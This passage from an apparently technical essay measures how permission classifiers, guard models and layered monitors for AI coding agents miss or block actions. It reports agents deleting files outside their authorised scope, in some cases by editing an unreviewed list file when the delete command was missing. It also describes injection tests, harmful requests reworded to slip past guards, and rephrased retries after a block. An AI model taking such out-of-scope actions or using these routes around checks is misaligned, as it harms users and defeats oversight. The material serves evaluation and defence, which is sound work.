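The August announcement also reports an injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 scenarios in which an agent encounters planted instructions, for example to leak data or commit fraud. Each scenario was run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review.

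The perfect score is weak evidence that auto mode works, because nearly every attack failed without it. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) succeeded without review, and about 42 succeeded with Auto-review. The test therefore provides stronger evidence for Auto-review than for auto mode, although Claude performed better overall.

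Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the systems in the test. A determined attacker would adjust them to the current model and its checks. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher's later attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

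### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

The least favorable published result for auto mode came from researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich soon after its release. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or clean up branches. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target and in how much was at stake. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. By the test's answer key, 142 of these affected at least one target that was not permitted, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%.

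Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. When the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect. This file was in the project folder, where auto mode allows edits without review. Such edits account for 51 of the 115 misses.

| | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
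|---|---|---|
| **All 253 actions** | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| **160 actions the classifier reviewed** | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| **93 file edits it did not review** | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The exemption is sensible for source code, which version control can restore. It is riskier when a file in the project controls a live system, as configuration files often do, because an edit may take effect before anyone reviews it.

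The unreviewed edits explain only part of the difference, because the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review. The main reason is probably that Ji and colleagues deliberately made authorisation hard to judge. In their test, permitted and forbidden targets have almost identical names, and many requests do not say exactly which target the user means. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, where someone had noticed the overreach. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not directly comparable and that theirs does not show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

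Their labels apply the answer key fairly reliably. A Claude model assigned them, and a person who checked 50 agreed with 44. In tasks labelled as higher risk, the classifier missed fewer unsafe actions (74.7% instead of 88.1%) but blocked more safe ones (34.8% instead of 9.2%). Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission check.

### When the user states the limits

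*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of that miss rate depends on what users leave out. Its November 2026 retest gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and to Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. The checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. None blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

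Yang and colleagues then found that for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the answer key relied on a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user asks for the deletion of outdated files for a range of support tickets, but the key permits deleting only the user's own files. The key is therefore often not the mechanical application of the prompt's limits that Ji and colleagues describe, and the 81% largely measures how well auto mode guesses unstated rules.

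By its own standard, auto mode should block anything the user has not authorised, so these misses still count against it. But a checker that applied that standard strictly to a vague request would also have to block deletions the user wanted. Without more information, it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Yang and colleagues supplied the missing information by adding to each request one sentence stating its limits, such as which environment, owner and project the agent could touch. They then asked each checker to judge the recorded actions again.

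| | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| **Codex** | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| **Qwen Code** | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for the original requests differ from the first run because the checkers do not always decide the same way. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 in three rounds. But stating the limits had a much larger effect than this variation and reduced both kinds of error.

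Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. This agrees with Qu and colleagues' finding that Claude Code stopped overstepping when the prompt described what it was allowed to do.

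Using a better model as the checker did not make up for missing limits. In Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model from the same company missed slightly more actions. As Claude Code's checker, Claude Opus 5.5 missed one of 24 actions, but only because it refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

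Tool results made little difference unless the user's limits were stated. Across ten versions of a common checker, adding tool results to the original requests left the miss rate at about 60%. When the limits were stated, adding them cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The benefit was largest when the agent cancelled jobs by number, because the owner's name appeared only in an earlier result. A checker like auto mode's, which does not receive tool results, therefore cannot verify some limits even when the user has stated them. Anthropic leaves the results out because instructions planted in them could mislead the checker, a risk Yang and colleagues did not test.

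Codex had a different problem: its reviewer approved some actions even after correctly rating their authorisation as low. The reviewer rates both the risk of an action and how far the user authorised it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough authorisation. In one round with the limits stated, the reviewer correctly gave a low authorisation rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually commenting that the action was small or reversible. That policy may be reasonable for a temporary file, but a user who has forbidden the agent to touch a colleague's work would expect it to obey.

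The sentences stating the limits came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users may not know in advance which files or jobs the agent will find, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken limits. They suggest that an agent should ask when the limits are unclear. But auto mode currently encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. One question about limits at the start of a task might still be a better use of people's attention than an approval request before every command, since people object to plans much more often than to commands.

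Another approach is to judge a command after it has run but before its effects become permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approval system for coding agents that rolls back any command the approver blocks. The approver can then see a mistaken deletion as a list of missing files, and so has less to predict. Rollback cannot recall a sent email, so outgoing messages must still be checked before they are sent.

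## Do several checks catch what one misses?

An approval system that rolls back bad commands but checks emails before they go out uses each checkpoint for the effects it handles better. A broader reason to check the request, the output and the consequence is that each provides information the others lack. A user may state in the prompt that they intend to hurt someone, a finished picture may contain nudity that nobody requested, and sometimes only the consequence shows whose files an agent has deleted.

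Layering checks can also let fewer harmful cases through. If two checks each miss a tenth of harmful cases, only one in a hundred gets past both, provided the second check does as well on the cases the first one missed as on the rest. But every extra check can also block harmless work.

### The arithmetic of combining checks

An any-flag stack blocks a case if any check flags it. A cascade blocks a case only if a first check flags it and a second, usually slower check also flags it. Doctors combine diagnostic tests in the same two ways, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

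Let *m* be a check's miss rate, *r* its recall and *f* its false positive rate. If the two checks make their errors independently, an any-flag stack has

miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂), or about *f*₁ + *f*₂ when both are small

and a cascade has

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

false positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

The formulas require the checks to be independent only in a narrow sense. Among harmful cases, a miss by one check must not make a miss by the other more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless cases. Any two useful checks will flag ransomware more often than a recipe, but they can still be independent in this sense.

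Suppose two independent checks each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and screen a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | One check | Any-flag stack | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests blocked** | 900 | 990 | 810 |
| **Harmful requests missed** | 100 | 10 | 190 |
| **Harmless requests blocked** | 9,990 | about 19,880 | about 100 |
| **Precision** | about 8% | about 5% | about 89% |

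Compared with a single check, the any-flag stack cuts misses to a tenth but doubles wrong blocks. The cascade nearly eliminates wrong blocks but misses almost twice as many harmful requests.

When errors are not independent, the any-flag stack misses more than the product of the two miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

share missed by both = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

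where *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. If each check misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5% of harmful cases instead of 1%. At a correlation of 1 they miss the same 10%, and the second check adds nothing. An any-flag stack never misses more than its best member does, so the risk of adding a check is wasted money and blocked work, not lower recall.

*SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered safeguards, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because checks often share training data or an underlying model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in an experiment that Knight and Leveson ran long before generative AI. They tested programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent,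 because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

### How often two checks miss the same cases

To test whether two checks miss harmful cases independently, we need to know how many each missed and how many both missed. OpenAI published those counts for the prompt and image checks on Images 2.0, but its newer system card, for Images 2.5, does not separate the two checks. Anthropic published the counts for auto mode and the paid testers, who judged the same dangerous commands.

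A third set comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The others were language models that judged the same text. The table includes the rules combined with one Claude model, and two Claude models combined.

| Pair of checks | Harmful cases | Missed by the better check | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
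|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt and image checks, standard mode** | 685 | 87 | 27 | 20 |
| **Prompt and image checks, thinking mode** | 464 | 107 | 58 | 56 |
| **Auto mode and human testers** | 1,053 | 116 | 110 | 100 |
| **Fixed rules and one AI judge** | 560 | 59 | 7 | 8 |
| **Two AI judges** | 560 | 59 | 29 | 6 |

OpenAI's two checks were close to independent. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 69% of the bad pictures that the image check missed, compared with 77% of all bad pictures. In thinking mode, the figures were 46% and 48%. Seven more bad pictures got past both checks in standard mode than expected if the checks were independent, which is at the edge of what chance would produce. However, the table omits any violation that both checks and OpenAI's grader missed.

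The human testers added almost nothing to auto mode. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, which would raise recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. The main reason is that they refused few commands of any kind. Even if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 and raised recall to 90.5%. The errors also overlapped somewhat. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier misses probably also tend to look harmless to people.

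Yang's results show how much the choice of a second check matters. The two AI judges were equally accurate, and each missed 59 actions. The rules were less accurate and missed 75, but they caught 52 of the 59 actions that one judge missed, while the other judge caught only 30. Using a model from another company hardly helped, because a DeepSeek judge made many of the same mistakes as the Claude models.

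Yang converts such counts into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(share missed by all checks) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates. Two checks that each miss 10% count as two layers if they jointly miss 1%, and as one layer if they jointly miss 10%. Any two AI judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge about 1.9 to 2.1, if a judge's request for human review counts as a miss. By the same formula, OpenAI's prompt and image checks were worth about 1.8 layers in standard mode and almost 2.0 in thinking mode.

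A check's accuracy when used alone doesn't predict how much it adds to other checks. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The extension added no catches to any stack of three judges, because those stacks already caught every action the new rules caught.

A check can also be independent of the others and still perform poorly. On a set of actions involving cloud services and other areas the original rules did not target, the rules missed 53%. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the errors of the rules and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang also did not test an attacker who adapts to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

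### Guards that catch what the model would refuse

A model trained to refuse harmful requests is already a check, so a guard in front of it matters only for harmful requests the model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall on those requests.

Karne started with 647 harmful requests from three public test collections. An AI model reworded each one into an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Two people checked a sample of 100 and agreed that the aim was unchanged in at least 97. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B responded to every version eight times, and a request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. It answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

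In all, the model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 86% of these requests, two automatic graders compared the answers with the original request and both rated at least one harmful.

Karne then tested seven monitors: four guard models, two probes and Latent Guard, which compares the main model's activations with averages from known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from real chatbot users. The first two columns below cover the indirect versions.

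| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-safeguard** | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| **WildGuard** | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| **Attention probe** | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| **Latent Guard** | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| **Linear probe** | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| **Llama Guard 3** | 26% | 4% | 321 |

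Every monitor caught requests that the model would have refused anyway more often than requests it would have answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. An ordinary test would hide much of this difference because it counts every catch equally. The gap was smaller with a second model, Qwen3-32B, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught its refused and answered requests about equally often.

The monitors may flag fewer of the requests the model answers partly because those requests are milder, but their verdicts on the same request also changed when only its wording did. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. Karne also left the text alone and shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference from indirect to blunt versions. The share of answered requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, whereas a random change of the same size had no effect. Both the model and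 the monitors seem to treat blunt language as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests.

### Why a second guard did not help

Karne tested all 21 possible pairs of the seven monitors, blocking a message if either monitor flagged it. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, reduced the misses from 153 to 108. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless messages, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 at that rate. When Karne tightened the thresholds so that each pair flagged no more than 1% of harmless messages in total, no pair beat the best single monitor. The best pair missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. When Karne averaged the two monitors' scores instead, one pair beat the best single monitor, missing 133.

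Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors missed more requests together than they would have if their errors were independent, but never by more than 23 of the 344, so this extra overlap was not the main problem. Even with independent errors, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

The larger loss came from sharing the false positive budget. For two monitors to stay within a combined 1%, each can flag only about half as many harmless messages as it could alone, so it needs a stricter threshold and catches less. WildGuard alone missed 177 requests at a 1% false positive rate and 221 at 0.5%. A second monitor has to make up for those 44 extra misses before the pair does better than WildGuard alone.

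Retraining a guard worked much better. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested them on the rest, again at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary messages. The third column uses XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

| Training data | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged | Recall on 24 other tests |
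|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (original guard)** | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| **Harmful requests as first worded** | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| **Harmful requests in three wordings** | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| **Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings** | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| **The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores** | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

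The guard learned shortcuts from its training data. When every indirect example was harmful, it began to flag indirect language itself. Adding harmless examples in the same three wordings removed most of those false alarms. A more obvious remedy, adding safe prompts from the OR-Bench collection that resemble harmful ones, backfired. A guard trained on the original wordings plus these prompts caught only 4% of the answered requests, apparently because it had learned that indirect requests on sensitive subjects are safe.

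The 89% is probably too high for other kinds of rewording, since the same process produced the training and test versions. The 11-point gain on the 24 unseen tests is better evidence that the improvement generalizes. Retraining also made the guards flag far more harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

### Different evidence and different methods

All of Karne's monitors worked from the request, either its words or the activations those words produced. OpenAI's prompt and image checks use different evidence, which probably explains why their misses overlapped so little. Checking the model's answers should similarly help catch Karne's indirect requests, since most of the answers were harmful, but Karne did not test this.

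The same pattern appears outside content moderation. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports tests on supplier payments in which false evidence misled only the monitors that read the affected record. Requiring approvals based on two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule.

Using different methods on the same evidence can also help. Yang's rules and judges are applied to the same text, but the rules match patterns while the judges interpret the action.

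Claude Code has two defences against prompt injection: a detector that looks for planted instructions in tool results, and an action classifier that never receives those results. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one alone. That is plausible, but the company has not published how many attacks each one missed, so nobody outside it can calculate how much their misses overlap.

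Two checkpoints may cover different actions rather than check the same action twice. Codex's reviewer never receives actions that stay inside the sandbox, so the sandbox and the reviewer handle separate sets of actions, and their miss rates can't be multiplied to get a combined rate.

Backups may complement a reviewer better than a second reviewer would. Codex's reviewer usually described the poorly authorised actions it approved as small or reversible, and if it was right, a backup could undo many of them. A backup would not help if the actions a check missed were mostly sent emails, because it can't unsend them.

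### The price of another layer

In OpenAI's 2025 image test, adding chat refusals reduced rule-breaking results but increased over-refusal. On the human testers' prompts, rule-breaking results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, while over-refusal rose from 5.9% to 14.4%, or about five percentage points for every point cut from rule-breaking results. On model-generated prompts, over-refusal rose by more than eleven points for every point cut.

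On realistic prompts, the extra layer changed each rate by only 0.3 points. Because permitted requests far outnumber forbidden ones in ordinary use, the layer would probably block many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Adding up each layer's false positives can also underestimate the total. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to harmful ones, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some of the safeguards change the model's instructions or input, so together they can cause refusals that none causes separately. The prompts were unusually difficult and the model was old, so the 83% rate can't be used to estimate how often a current product would refuse. But the gap between 60 and 83 is a reason to measure the whole stack's error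 rate instead of predicting it from the parts.

### A second look

A cascade is the usual way to keep false positives down. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains how HIV testing uses one. A sensitive first test finds nearly everyone who may be infected, and a more specific second test confirms which of them are. The second test can be slow or expensive because only people with a positive first result need it.

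Auto mode's classifier works the same way. In the March 2026 test, its second stage cut recall on overeager actions from 93.4% to 83%, so it kept about 89% of the true flags. It also cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, keeping about 5% of the false flags. On the synthetic data leaks, it kept 96% of the true flags.

Suppose one call in a thousand were overeager. In a million calls, the second stage would clear about 80,900 harmless calls and 104 overeager ones that the first stage had flagged, or roughly 780 harmless calls for each overeager one. The share of flagged calls that were overeager would rise from about 1% to 17%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, and the number of overeager calls cleared is also uncertain because it is based on about five of the 52 actions in the test.

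Both stages of auto mode use the same model and material. That would be a weakness in an any-flag stack, but similar judgement can help in a cascade. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more likely to confirm the true cases that the first one found. But it may also confirm the first test's false alarms. Auto mode's second stage mostly avoids this, probably because it reasons before deciding and does not have the first stage's instruction to block when in doubt.

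### Long sessions and recoverable blocks

If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 calls is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

With the first stage alone, the same session would have about 17 wrong blocks.

Wrong blocks may affect fewer real sessions than the 0.4% rate per call suggests. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, included any block, right or wrong. At 0.4% per call, a session would reach a 10% chance of a wrong block after about 26 calls. Gusto's sessions may involve few reviewed calls, wrong blocks may cluster in a few sessions, or the classifier may have improved since March.

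In auto mode, a wrong block usually leads to only one retry. If a wrong block ended the session instead, more than half of all 200-call sessions would fail unnecessarily.

That difference also changes how suspicious the classifier should be before it blocks. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is harmful and runs, and *C* the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is the better choice when the expected loss from allowing the action exceeds the expected cost of blocking it:

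*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a harmful action would destroy 200 hours of work. If a wrong block ends the session and wastes two hours, the classifier should block once the probability of harm exceeds about 1%. If a wrong block only means a one-minute retry, it should block at about 0.008%. The first stage of a cascade can be even stricter, because its false alarms usually lead only to a second check.

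By contrast, a backup that can restore 95% of the work cuts the loss to ten hours and, with one-minute retries, raises the threshold to about 0.17%. The best setting for action review therefore depends on what the consequence layer can undo.

Retries are also risky because an agent may respond to a correct block by trying the same harmful action in another form. Auto mode asks the user after three blocks in a row, but if each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through about 43% of the time.
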